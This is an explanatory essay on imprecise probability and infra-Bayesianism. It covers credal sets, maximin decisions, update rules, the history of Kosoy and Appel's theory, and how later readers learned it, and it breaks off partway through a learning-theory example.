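# Whether to study imprecise probability before infra-Bayesianism

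## What are imprecise probability and infra-Bayesianism?

Imprecise probability represents a belief by a set of probability distributions, or by lower and upper probabilities, instead of the single distribution used in ordinary probability theory. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020. The theory generalises the older field's sets of distributions and applies them to agents that must act in a world more complicated than any model they can hold. It is part of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but the mathematics applies to any agent that learns and chooses.

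### Belief as a set of distributions

Imprecise probability and infra-Bayesianism both depart from Bayesianism. A Bayesian agent assigns a single probability to each event and chooses the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A common complaint is that nobody's evidence supports so much precision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the example of the chance that the mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. A forecaster who answers 0.75 would struggle to justify that number over 0.75001.

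In imprecise probability, the forecaster may answer with a set of probability distributions. The standard form is the credal set, a closed convex set that represents one state of belief. Convex means the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means it contains its own boundary. For an event that either happens or does not, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. When Kosoy explained infra-Bayesianism on the podcast AXRP in 2021, her example was the interval from 0.3 to 0.45.

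Take a bet on that event that costs 4 and pays 10. At probability *p* its expected value is 10*p* − 4, which comes to −1 at *p* = 0.3 and to 0.5 at *p* = 0.45. The smallest expected value of a payoff over the credal set is its lower expectation, here −1; the older literature calls it a lower prevision. The largest, here 0.5, is the upper expectation. For a credal set *K* and a payoff *f*,

$$\underline{E}_K[f] = \min_{P \in K} E_P[f], \qquad \overline{E}_K[f] = \max_{P \in K} E_P[f].$$

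Infra-Bayesianism uses the maximin rule, which chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected value over the credal set. Refusing the bet is worth 0, which is better than the worst case for buying it, so a maximin agent refuses. It also refuses to sell the bet at the same price, because selling has an expected value of 4 − 10*p*, which can be as low as −0.5. The agent buys at prices below 3, sells at prices above 4.5, and does neither in between. A Bayesian agent has a single value of *p*, so it buys at any price below 10*p* and sells at any price above it.

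With more than two outcomes, a single probability interval is generally not enough to describe a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version of economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem in which an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The credal set contains every distribution that gives red one third and splits the remaining two thirds between blue and yellow. Four bets that each pay 1 then have the following results.

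| The bet wins on | Probability of winning | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many experimental subjects prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on blue-or-yellow to betting on red-or-yellow. No single distribution fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. The maximin rule produces both. This is weaker evidence about how people choose than it looks, since some experiments find the pattern less common than its fame suggests, and some economists attribute it to subjects' suspicion that whoever offers the bet has an advantage.

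Lower expectations do not add up as ordinary expected values do. In the table, blue and yellow each have a lower expectation of 0, but a bet on both together has 2/3. Recording only the intervals for blue and yellow loses the fact that the two colours share a fixed total. Randomising can also help. An agent that flips a fair coin to choose between blue and yellow has a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the urn contains, while betting on either colour alone guarantees nothing. In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) notes that this differs from the Bayesian case, where some deterministic choice is always at least as good as any random one. She also explains that requiring closed convex sets does no harm, because filling in the gaps and edges of an arbitrary set of distributions leaves the worst-case expected value of every option unchanged.

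Doubts about representing a belief with a single number go back at least to George Boole in 1854. The philosopher Isaac Levi named the credal set, and Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* gave a general theory that is still one of the field's standard foundations. Statisticians, philosophers of rational belief, economists who study choice under ambiguity, engineers and computer scientists all use such models. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) recall in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that the maximin rule follows from natural axioms on preferences.

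### Worlds that fit no hypothesis

Kosoy and Appel came to these sets through a problem about learning. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses, each describing one way the environment might be. If the true environment is among the hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero, the learner's predictions come to match what happens. This is not guaranteed when the true environment matches none of the hypotheses, a situation called nonrealizability.

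How badly things then go depends on the case. Brittany Gelb's introductory essay, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), describes a learner who watches a sequence of coin flips and assumes the coin has a fixed unknown bias, with all biases equally likely at the start. The learner's probability for heads on the next flip is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two. If the flips strictly alternate, this probability settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best available approximation. If the flips instead come in blocks that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), it never settles. After the fifth block, the learner has seen 21 heads in 31 flips and gives heads a probability of two thirds, just before 32 tails in a row. The learner makes the same kind of error at the end of every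 later block, alternately favoring tails and heads.

Learners in the real world normally face nonrealizability because the world is too large for them to model exactly. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020; Diffractor is Appel's online name), the post that introduced the theory, points out that the world contains the learner itself and may contain other learners more complex than it is. A learner cannot hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than it can perform. Two learners that try to model each other have the same problem, because if Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation ends.

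A commenter on Gelb's essay objected that learning need not involve simulation. Suppose a machine reports either the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections at all, and a learner must work out which. Both quantities are very hard to compute in general, but a learner that may choose the network can settle the question with one query by submitting a network in which every point connects to every other. A reply granted the point but called such cases contrived. Bayesians could solve the problem with a class of hypotheses that people can write down, that a program can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe, but nobody has a candidate.

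Kosoy addresses the problem by letting a hypothesis be incomplete. Her example on AXRP was an infinite sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that all the even-numbered bits are zero, which leaves the odd bits unconstrained. The corresponding credal set contains all distributions that assign probability one to the even bits being zero. It is convex because any mixture of two such distributions also assigns that event probability one. The odd bits can come from any process, including one that no computer could reproduce.

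Suppose an agent with this hypothesis guesses each bit and earns 1 for every correct guess. On an even bit, it guesses zero and has a lower expectation of 1. On an odd bit, either guess has a lower expectation of 0, because the set contains distributions under which that guess is certainly wrong. Guessing by a coin flip that the environment cannot anticipate raises the lower expectation to one half, so the agent randomizes on odd bits.

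### Why an average over the set is not enough

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave Kosoy the natural Bayesian reply, asking why one shouldn't put a probability distribution over the members of the credal set and average them. The average is itself a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits. If it treats them as fair coin flips, it gives probability one to half of them being ones in the long run, which the original hypothesis did not claim. An average over coins of every possible bias is more flexible, but Gelb's doubling blocks defeat exactly that belief.

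Kosoy's general argument is that every distribution a learner can work with has limited complexity, and so does every average of them that it can compute. A Bayesian agent therefore has, in her words, "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", so it gives probability one to something false. Walley distinguishes a correct but unknown probability from real indeterminacy. Averaging is a sensible response in the first case, when the learner has not yet identified the correct distribution, but a poor one when it has no usable distribution to identify.

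The averaged belief does no harm while nothing depends on the odd bits, but it leads to losses when something in the environment responds to the agent, as in a thought experiment of Gelb's. A powerful predictor, Omega, has two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is yes with probability one half. Omega asks Bob one of them, and Bob may decline or bet on the answer, winning 1.1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet does not influence the truth, so he expects to gain 0.05 from betting. But Omega knows the true answers and foresees how Bob would answer each question. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one he would get wrong. His actual expected gain is therefore 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1, or −0.475.

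Gelb's other player, Ingrid, holds a credal set that leaves open how Omega chooses. For any answers she might give, the set contains a distribution in which Omega picks against her, so betting has a negative lower expectation and she declines. Bob could protect himself by supposing that his own bets influence the answers, but that is an odd view of cause and effect. The example is stylised, with a predictor built to beat Bob, but it isolates what the credal set adds, which is that Ingrid can have no opinion at all about how Omega chooses.

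### A prior over credal sets

An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many credal sets, each serving as a hypothesis, as a Bayesian has a prior over distributions. One hypothesis might fix the even bits at zero, another might fix them at one, and a third might set them to the binary digits of pi. To evaluate a plan, the agent takes the lower expectation under each hypothesis and averages these values, weighted by the prior.

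The agent finds the worst case within each set, then takes the weighted average of those values. Suppose it gives weight one half to the interval from 0.3 to 0.45 and one half to the interval from 0.6 to 0.8. The bet that costs 4 and pays 10 has a lower expectation of −1 under the first and 2 under the second, so its overall value is 0.5 and the agent now takes it. Kosoy points out that one can equally merge the sets first, by averaging every possible pair of distributions with one from each set. Here that gives the interval from 0.45 to 0.625, whose worst case is again 10 × 0.45 − 4 = 0.5. A single interval from 0.3 to 0.8 would be a different belief, with a lower expectation of −1, because it discards the weights.

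If the true environment lies inside one of the sets, the agent can learn this and benefit from it. This condition resembles a weaker form of realizability, since a hypothesis only has to contain the environment rather than match it. The set of all distributions contains every environment but is useless because it excludes nothing, so the practical question is whether a learner can have sets broad enough to contain the true environment and narrow enough to be useful.

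Kosoy's thesis gives an example with traffic lights. Residents of one district drive to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is a constant that the learner can discover, while the split between the two destinations changes with the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights. A hypothesis specifies the expected total but not the split.

Her framework for such problems, now called robust bandits, is a repeated game. An adversary secretly picks the true hypothesis, which assigns a credal set to each available action. In each round the learner chooses an action, the adversary chooses any distribution from that action's set, and the learner sees an outcome and collects a reward. The learner's regret is its shortfall against an agent that knew the credal sets from the start but not the adversary's choices, and a regret bound limits how large that shortfall can get.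 Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for one family of these games whose regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also prove that several small extensions of the family are computationally intractable. The guarantee therefore covers only a narrow class of games so far. It also ensures only that the learner matches the best worst-case result, which may be well below what the actual environment would have allowed.

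### Beyond credal sets

Credal sets are the simplest case in infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Appel introduced a more general object, the infradistribution, because they found no satisfactory way to update sets of probability distributions on evidence. An infradistribution is a closed convex set of a-measures that meets certain further conditions. An a-measure is a measure whose total mass need not be one, paired with a constant that is added to expected utility.

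Kosoy finds an equivalent description more elegant. A probability distribution assigns each payoff an expected value, and it does so linearly, so the value of a sum is the sum of the values. An infradistribution also assigns each payoff a value, but it replaces linearity with two weaker properties: a better payoff never gets a lower value, and a blend of payoffs is worth at least the same blend of their values. The urn bets on blue and yellow illustrate the second property, since each is worth nothing alone but they are worth two thirds together.

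An infradistribution that is just a credal set is called a crisp infradistribution. The short entry *infra-Bayesianism* in nLab, an online mathematics reference, describes infradistributions as a generalisation of credal sets, which themselves generalise probability distributions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds on Walley's and Levi's work, but cites the extra constant as the reason infra-Bayesianism is not simply an application of credal sets.

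Infra-Bayesianism is also part of the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy's programme for AI alignment. She first set out the agenda in 2018, and her update, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), gives its goal as a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She argues that such a theory would let researchers prove within a model that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least form well-supported conjectures, and better judge whether experimental results will carry over to new systems. Her starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and maximises expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, and in her account it has several other defects, including problems with nonrealizability, irreversible mistakes and goals that concern things the agent never observes. Kosoy complains that people often conflate the agenda with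 infra-Bayesianism.

### What prior study might do

Studying imprecise probability first could help a newcomer learn infra-Bayesianism faster. Gelb's sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, uses only credal sets to keep the mathematics simple, and somebody who already knows lower expectations and the maximin rule would recognise much of it. Studying the older field first could instead mislead them, because Kosoy and Appel replaced parts of its theory, above all the rule for updating, and a reader trained in that theory may have habits to unlearn. Or it could do no harm but take more time than it saves. Kosoy's *learning theoretic agenda reading list* already includes books on functional analysis, probability, game theory, bandit algorithms and computational complexity, and the credal sets that a beginner needs take up a few pages.

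## Did the founders of infra-Bayesianism study imprecise probability first?

Kosoy says she had read little imprecise probability when she had the idea for infra-Bayesianism. Appel does not mention any reading in the field when describing their work. Kosoy came to sets of distributions through a problem about learning agents, and for years she worked with them but called them something else. She and Appel then developed a rule for updating them, and by 2022 she was crediting two economists with an equivalent rule from 1993.

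### Sets of distributions under another name

Hutter had asked what happens when several AIXI agents meet, a question that became known as the grain of truth problem. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable but AIXI is not, so an AIXI agent has no hypothesis that correctly describes another one. Limiting both agents to realistic computing power brings back the problem that neither can simulate the other.

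Kosoy addressed this problem in *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes-Savage agents*, a forum post that predates her first paper on the subject. The leading attempt to solve it at the time gave every agent access to the same "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about what agents using it will do. She objected that a solution should not depend on all the agents sharing one oracle. She instead let an agent know some facts about another agent's behaviour without being able to simulate it.

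Kosoy called such partial knowledge an incomplete model and represented it by a convex set of probability distributions. Her simplest example is a model of two bits that states only that they differ. It assigns no probability to 01 or 10, so the set contains every distribution over those two outcomes. This is a credal set, though the post does not use that term or mention imprecise probability. She drew on neighbouring fields, describing the uncertainty inside the set as Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, and taking her decision rule from the statistician Leonard Savage.

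Savage's rule is minimax regret. The regret of an option under a distribution *P* is the amount by which its expected value falls short of the best option's:

$$R(s,P) = \max_{t} E_P[u(t)] - E_P[u(s)].$$

The agent picks the option, or random mixture of options, whose largest regret over the set is smallest. The earlier bet costs 4 and pays 10 on an event with a probability between 0.3 and 0.45. Buying has a regret of 1 at the low end, and refusing has a regret of 0.5 at the high end. Buying with probability one third gives a regret of one third at both ends, so the agent does that, whereas a maximin agent refuses.

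Kosoy considered and rejected the maximin rule in that post. Suppose an agent plays several slot machines with unknown payoffs. However well a machine has paid so far, its guaranteed future payoff is still only the lowest possible one, so the rule gives the agent no reason to prefer one machine to another. Infra-Bayesianism uses the maximin rule anyway, because its prior over credal sets lets the agent learn which machines pay well.

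She also noticed in that post that an agent may abandon its original plan if it updates its set of distributions and then applies minimax regret again. She called this dynamic inconsistency and avoided it by having the agent fix its entire policy in advance. So she had found the main difficulty with updating credal sets several years before she and Appel tried to solve it.

### The 2017 paper

Kosoy next tried to do without a special decision rule. In *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction*, she proposed an agent that maximises ordinary expected utility but takes its probabilities from an internal prediction market. The idea came from logical induction, a method Scott Garrabrant and colleagues had developed for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. She worked out the mathematics of the forecasting part in another post, *Learning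 incomplete models using dominant markets*, and then in a paper.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) shows how to predict an infinite sequence of observations given a list of incomplete models, at least one of which might be true. A collection of gamblers bets against the forecast, and the forecaster chooses probabilities at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, so no single gambler can win without limit. For each incomplete model, Kosoy constructs gamblers who expect to profit whenever the true process lies inside the model's set of probability distributions and the forecast lies outside it. Since these gamblers cannot keep winning forever, the forecast must approach the set if the true process lies inside it.

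The resulting theorem covers every true model on the list at once. If the true process belongs to a model's set, the forecast converges to that set with probability one. In one of her examples, every second bit copies the bit before it, and the copied bits can come from any process. The forecaster eventually gives the copying a probability close to one. In another, each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and the model requires only that each value has a probability of at least 0.1. This model covers any process seen through a noisy sensor that outputs a uniformly random value 30 percent of the time.

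These are results about credal sets, but none of the paper's nine references comes from the literature on imprecise probability. Kosoy cites textbooks on learning theory and probability, Hutter's list of open problems, and work on combining predictions. The closest is a paper on "defensive forecasting" by Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer, who also obtain forecasts by setting them against a gambler. Kosoy also cites one work from mathematical economics, for a technical theorem that she thanks Michael Greinecker for pointing out.

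She nevertheless arrived at the older field's standard update. When there are finitely many possible histories, the set that remains after the evidence *y* is

$$K_y = \overline{\{P(\cdot \mid y) : P \in K,\ P(y) > 0\}},$$

where the bar means that the set includes its boundary. The formula conditions every distribution that gives the evidence a positive probability, which is the generalized Bayes rule in all but name. Kosoy also proves that the updated set is still convex. A reader of Walley would have known the rule already, although the proof takes only a few lines. It causes no trouble in this paper because the forecaster has no decisions to make, and dynamic inconsistency concerns decisions.

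### Five months in 2020

Appel found Kosoy's scattered posts about incomplete models interesting and thought they deserved to be collected in a short write-up. By their account, when they examined the mathematics, "it didn't really work". Kosoy then found a more general object that included the earlier ideas as special cases, and the project grew. They published the introduction on 26 August 2020 after five months of work, so they started around the end of March. Kosoy contributed almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote everything up and filled in the proofs Kosoy had sketched.

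Updating was one reason for the growth. Earlier work on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting for rewards, had given the founders a suitable space of environments and a notion of update for single environments. But they write that they "could find no good update rule" for a set of environments. This could mean that they looked for a published rule or only that they tried to derive one. They do describe searching the literature for results on learning under nonrealizability. The best result they found for passive Bayesian prediction was a theorem by Cosma Shalizi, which assumes that the environment's long-run behaviour is stable.

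By then they knew the older field existed. They describe infra-Bayesianism as building on "imprecise probability", and the quotation marks are theirs. On AXRP in March 2021, Kosoy said she had not invented the theory from scratch but "did not really read much about imprecise probability" when she had the idea, and had probably only heard of it vaguely. Her account fits the 2017 paper's references, but she was recalling it years later, and "the idea" could mean either incomplete models or the 2020 theory.

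Appel's background is harder to establish, because the introduction explains how the project began and who did what, but not what Appel had read beforehand. Appel's contribution began with Kosoy's posts, which presented the sets without referring to the older literature, so someone with the necessary mathematics could have joined the project through those posts alone. Appel may still have known something of the field.

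### The rule was already in the literature

The economists were Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), they stated and justified update rules for people whose beliefs do not fit a single probability distribution. They wanted the rules for economic models, in which agents often have to respond to new information. They had circulated the work as a discussion paper in 1991.

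Kosoy acknowledged the overlap in a 2022 forum exchange with Abram Demski, another AI alignment researcher. Demski had written that researchers in imprecise probability "haven't come up with a good update rule", and that infra-Bayesianism generalised their theory partly to fix this. He had forgotten why updating every distribution in the set was wrong. Kosoy replied that it leads to dynamic inconsistency, and that the correct rule was already in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper. She said the paper described beliefs as orderings of actions, without a-measures or functionals on payoffs, but that the result was equivalent.

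She made the same concession to Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an AXRP episode from April 2022. He had summarised her contribution as a coherent way of combining imprecise probability with an update rule and decisions over time. "I have to admit", she began, that an equivalent rule already existed. She went on to claim three things as new:

- the mathematical language for the rule, in terms of convex sets of a-measures or concave functionals;
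- the combination of these ideas with reinforcement learning, including regret bounds;
- the application to problems in which something predicts the agent's choice, where the theory recommends much the same behaviour as functional decision theory, an existing proposal for handling such cases.

The equivalence is Kosoy's own judgement, but she had an incentive to claim the opposite. The equivalence also doesn't undermine her main claim, made in the 2021 interview and repeated in her reply to Demski, that the chief novelty is the connection between imprecise probability and reinforcement learning. She doubted his suggestion that the theory needed a good update rule to work. Good learning algorithms seemed more important to her in practice, and she had only begun to work on those.

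Neither founder has said when they learned of the 1993 paper. The 2020 introduction does not cite it. Kosoy did not mention it in the 2021 interview, although she discussed at some length why a consistent update needs something more general than a set of probability distributions. The two acknowledgements from 2022 are the earliest available. She probably came across the paper between March 2021 and spring 2022, but she may have known of it earlier and had no occasion to mention it.

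### Would the older literature have helped them?

Studying imprecise probability first would have saved the founders some work and let them describe more accurately what was new. Kosoy derived the convex sets and the conditioning rule herself, though both were already in the standard texts. Demski and Filan, two well-informed readers, took the update rule to be one of the theory's main contributions, and anyone who relied on the introduction could have made the same mistake.

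It is much less certain that studying imprecise probability first would have saved the founders the five months. Walley's book appeared two years before the 1993 paper, and its update rule is the generalized Bayes rule, which Kosoy already had and which fails for decisions. The 1993 paper's abstract mentions non-additive probabilities, maximum likelihood and the foundations of classical statistics, but not dynamic consistency, so it would not have drawn much attention from somebody looking for a solution. Even somebody who had taken a thorough course in imprecise probability might have missed the paper. The founders would still have had to develop the a-measures, the theorems connecting them to functionals and the treatment of environments that respond to an agent's policy.

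Other fields also have relevant results. Kosoy told Demski that a 2020 paper on zero-sum games by Tian and colleagues could be read as a regret bound for an infra-Bayesian version of reinforcement learning. The maximin rule in effect gives the agent an opponent, so a theorem about games can apply directly. To avoid all repetition, a founder would also have needed to read game theory, online learning and the economics of ambiguity.

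### Founders and learners

The founders' example shows that a strong mathematician can work on these ideas without first studying imprecise probability. It is weak evidence about anyone else, because there are only two founders, one of whom has said nothing about this, and people who tried a similar route and gave up would have left no theory behind. Kosoy's 2017 proof uses fixed-point theorems, the separation of convex sets and the theory of fair games over time. Somebody who can use those tools can work out the basic properties of a credal set as needed, while a newcomer without them may find a slower introduction useful.

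Kosoy also had several years of practice. She began with two bits, moved on to infinite sequences, tried one decision rule and later adopted another, and ran into dynamic inconsistency. By 2020 she understood the elementary theory of credal sets well, having built much of it for her own purposes, but she had skipped the books and papers on imprecise probability. A newcomer who skips them too, and lacks her practice, needs another way to get the same understanding.

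However, a newcomer learning a finished theory mainly needs the definitions and the reasons for them, and an infra-Bayesian text can supply both. Such a reader would lose little by missing the 1993 paper, as long as the text explains the update rule properly. People inventing a theory need to know what others have published, because otherwise they may spend months on a known result or claim it as their own. Newcomers who go on to do research will likewise need to check whether an economist, a statistician or a game theorist has already proved what they are about to prove.

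In a later comment on the introduction, Appel recommended a set of exercises that let readers reinvent a good part of the theory themselves, arguing that working through proofs teaches more than reading the old posts. Kosoy learned the theory in a similar way, but without problems that someone else had already chosen and ordered. Appel warned that the exercises were uneven in difficulty and gave little motivation.

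## What do later researchers and readers say about how they got in?

Few people have written about learning infra-Bayesianism, and many of those who have were explaining why they had stopped. In March 2022, Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering* advertised for somebody who could explain the theory more clearly than its founders had. His exchange with Kosoy about the update rule is in the comments on that post, where several readers also described their difficulties. Demski thought the theory very promising, but after working carefully through the first three posts of the 2020 sequence and returning to his notes more than once, he was still not fluent enough to use the ideas confidently in his own research. Several people had told him that they "bounced off" the posts, and he was tempted to call this a near-universal experience.

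Someone who wants to hire an explainer has a reason to stress the need for one, and a handful of conversations is a small sample. Demski's report about himself is harder to discount because he works on the problems the theory addresses, wanted it to succeed, and had spent a lot of time on it.

### Nine accounts

Two commenters on the advertisement said they had given up on the existing explanations. One had a background in mathematics and had once been excited about rigorous mathematical work on alignment. The other went back to the sequence and found that they had "read" (their quotation marks) four posts before stopping.

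Other people got further. Adam Shimi wrote a long guide to the 2020 posts in January 2021, with the founders answering his questions. Jack Parker and Connall Garrod made a series of introductory videos during a research fellowship in summer 2022, with Appel as their mentor. David Matolcsi was on a research scholarship when he wrote *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), which covers the part of the theory he understood best. He published a critical review of the whole theory on the same day. Later in 2023 a forum writer called Lorxus wrote a new explanation of about 12,000 words, and one reader replied that they could follow neither it nor the original.

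Two writers started closer to imprecise probability, the older field. In *Imprecise Probability I*, the forum writer Self-Embedded Agent explained credal sets through the prices at which a trader will buy and sell. In *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* (2025), Cole Wyeth described how his work on semimeasures led him to imprecise probability. The table lists only the backgrounds people stated in these accounts.

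| Reader | Stated background | What they worked on, and for how long | What stopped or slowed them | Imprecise probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demski, 2022 | None stated | Three posts of the 2020 sequence, with later returns to his notes | Not fluent enough to apply the ideas | Uses it to explain the theory |
| Commenter on the advertisement | Mathematics | The existing explanations; no time given | Could not tell whether the effort was worthwhile | Not mentioned |
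| Second commenter | None stated | Four posts of the sequence; no time given | Length, and no plain statement of what the central object is | Not mentioned |
| Shimi, 2021 | Limited reading in measure theory and functional analysis | The 2020 posts, with the founders' help; no time given | Abstraction, and about twenty Wikipedia pages | Mentioned in passing |
| Parker and Garrod, 2022 | None stated | Appel's exercises; about 400 hours in total | Posts that assume graduate-level mathematics | Not mentioned in their announcement |
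| Matolcsi, 2023 | None stated | Kosoy's writings and a textbook on bandit algorithms; no time given | Doubts about what the theory has achieved | Textbook is on learning theory instead |
| Reader of Lorxus, 2023 | Some linear algebra, very little topology, no measure theory | The sequence and Lorxus's explanation, in repeated attempts | Missing prerequisites | Describes a set of distributions without naming the field |
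| Self-Embedded Agent | None stated | Not stated | Infradistributions | The subject of the post |
| Wyeth, 2025 | Research on semimeasures with Marcus Hutter | Months on an integral that the older field already had | Kosoy's framework and notation | Found it after doing the work |

### The idea of a set of distributions

The commenter who stopped after four posts still could not say in words what an inframeasure is (the 2020 posts' name for a close relative of the infradistribution). Their best guess was a Bayesian model whose possibilities were themselves Bayesian agents with incompatible priors, so that the point was to "put some bayes in your bayes". This replaces a set of distributions with a distribution over distributions, which brings back the averaging that the theory is meant to avoid. Demski corrected it by first explaining the sets of distributions and worst-case reasoning used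 in imprecise probability, then introducing infradistributions as a generalisation of such sets.

The same commenter searched for videos on "inframeasure theory", found none, and correctly concluded that the posts contained original research that no textbook covered yet. But textbooks had covered the underlying sets of distributions for decades, and a search for "imprecise probability" would have found them. The founders mentioned this older field in their introduction, but a reader who did not already know it was important could easily miss the two-word mention.

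Somebody else in the thread asked whether beta and gamma distributions were infradistributions, reasoning that each name covers a set of distributions. A beta distribution describes an unknown proportion between 0 and 1, and two numbers fix its shape. The beta distributions form a set but not a credal set, because a credal set contains every mixture of its members. For example, an equal mixture of a beta distribution with a peak near 0.2 and another with a peak near 0.8 has both peaks, but no single beta distribution has two peaks inside the interval. Anybody who had worked through the definition of a credal set would have known to check whether the set contained its mixtures.

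Earlier reading would have helped most clearly in these cases, and a page or two would have been enough each time. The reader of Lorxus's explanation had done no such reading. They knew some linear algebra and stopped following the topology soon after the definition of an open set, but still guessed that the theory keeps a convex set of distributions, eliminates those the evidence rules out, and chooses by the lowest expected value among the rest.

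The reader suspected that their guess was wrong but could not say why. Its first and last parts are right for credal sets, but its treatment of evidence is wrong. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias between 0.3 and 0.45 and lands heads ten times in a row. Every bias in the interval makes that run unlikely, but none makes it impossible, so the reader's rule would eliminate nothing however long the run continued. The generalized Bayes rule conditions the distributions instead of eliminating them, but it leads to the dynamic inconsistency that Kosoy had encountered years before. Without help, the reader had reached the starting point of imprecise probability and come close to the main difficulty in infra-Bayesianism.

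Another person in that discussion explained the idea with bets on rain, where there is a range of odds at which one would take neither side. Self-Embedded Agent uses the same gap, which traders call the bid-ask spread, to describe situations where other people know more. Before a company announces its earnings, traders expect somebody to have private information, so they protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices.

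Some readers found Kosoy's interview on the podcast AXRP more helpful than the posts. Rohin Shah, who summarised alignment research for a newsletter, credited it with finally helping him understand the sequence well enough to describe it. A commenter on Demski's advertisement thought the interview was the first thing on the subject they had not given up on, and another found one paragraph of it especially enlightening. In the interview, Kosoy used an interval of probabilities and a sequence of bits to explain the central idea of imprecise probability and why it matters. None of these readers reports reading a book on imprecise probability before or after.

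### The mathematics

Demski wrote that applicants for the job would mainly need to understand topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis, and that knowing reinforcement learning theory would be a bonus. He did not ask for imprecise probability, although a few comments later he used it to explain infra-Bayesianism.

Infra-Bayesianism requires functional analysis, which extends linear algebra to spaces with infinitely many dimensions, because an agent that acts forever has infinitely many possible histories. A measure on those histories is a point in an infinite-dimensional space, where closed sets have to be defined carefully. Shimi admitted that he could not follow everything without switching between about twenty Wikipedia pages, and still had trouble with the abstractions.

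He got around this by assuming that there are only finitely many outcomes. A measure is then a short list of non-negative numbers, and an a-measure is the same list with a constant added at the end. The value of a payoff is the sum of each outcome's payoff times its measure, plus the constant. Suppose there are two outcomes and the payoff is 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Under an a-measure that gives the outcomes 0.3 and 0.5, with a constant of 0.1, the payoff's value is 0.4. Under one that gives them 0.6 and 0.4, with a constant of 0, its value is 0.6. A set containing only these two a-measures and their mixtures assigns the payoff the smaller value, 0.4.

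In a credal set, every list of probabilities adds up to one and every constant is zero. A reader who has practised lower expectations would find only infra-Bayesianism's constants and changing totals new, so imprecise probability helps somewhat with the finite case, but much less with the infinite one. A rigorous course in imprecise probability would teach some convex analysis, but a student could spend a long time on urns and betting prices without meeting an infinite-dimensional space.

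The people who got furthest needed to do more than read. Appel had heard that the posts on infra-Bayesianism were "quite a formidable body of work to chew through", and wrote a problem sheet in response, *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (2022). Parker, Garrod and Thomas Larsen reworked it, adding definitions, proof sketches and commentary. Larsen had published his own explanation of the theory a few months earlier.

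The sheet begins with ordinary functions. Readers first prove that an affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and then that a concave function equals, at each point, the lowest of the straight lines on or above its graph. They then prove the same things about functionals, which take a whole payoff and return a number, and match the simplest functionals with measures. Finally, they show that a concave functional with a few further properties returns the smallest value from some set of a-measures.

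One commenter on the exercises posted answers to most of the problems and wrote "Oh hey, worst case selection! That's neat." on reaching the last result. A reader who knew what a lower expectation was would have expected that result and might have worked with more purpose, but would still have had to find every proof. Another commenter worried that people with no mathematical training might get hopelessly stuck or wrongly believe they had proved something. They suggested adding a guide to writing proofs, which a book on credal sets would be unlikely to include.

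Parker and Garrod learned the theory mainly by working on the original version of these exercises together. They estimate this took about 400 hours in total, or 200 hours each if they split it equally, which is about five weeks of full-time work. They then spent another 320 hours writing, filming and editing. Of the nine accounts, only theirs gives a time for learning infra-Bayesianism itself, and they had a mentor and a fellowship. They wanted to understand the subject well enough to teach it, so someone who wanted only the main idea would need far less time. They also thought the original posts were accessible only to people with graduate-level mathematics, and that even those people would benefit from a gentle overview first. They intended their own videos as that overview, and four of the videos cover preliminary topics.

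### Learning theory

Of the readers, Matolcsi says most clearly which book he learned the background from. He used *Bandit Algorithms*, by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári, a textbook on agents that repeatedly choose between actions with unknown results. He needed it to explain the motivation for infra-Bayesianism, which depends on what ordinary learning guarantees leave out.

In one of Matolcsi's examples, an agent chooses each turn between a good action and a bad one, and the bad action always has a higher loss. The agent assumes that it is in a bandit environment, meaning that what it observes in a turn depends only on its action in that turn. Matolcsi gives it a strange policy of playing the bad action for as long as its observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1, then switching permanently to the good action once the pattern breaks.

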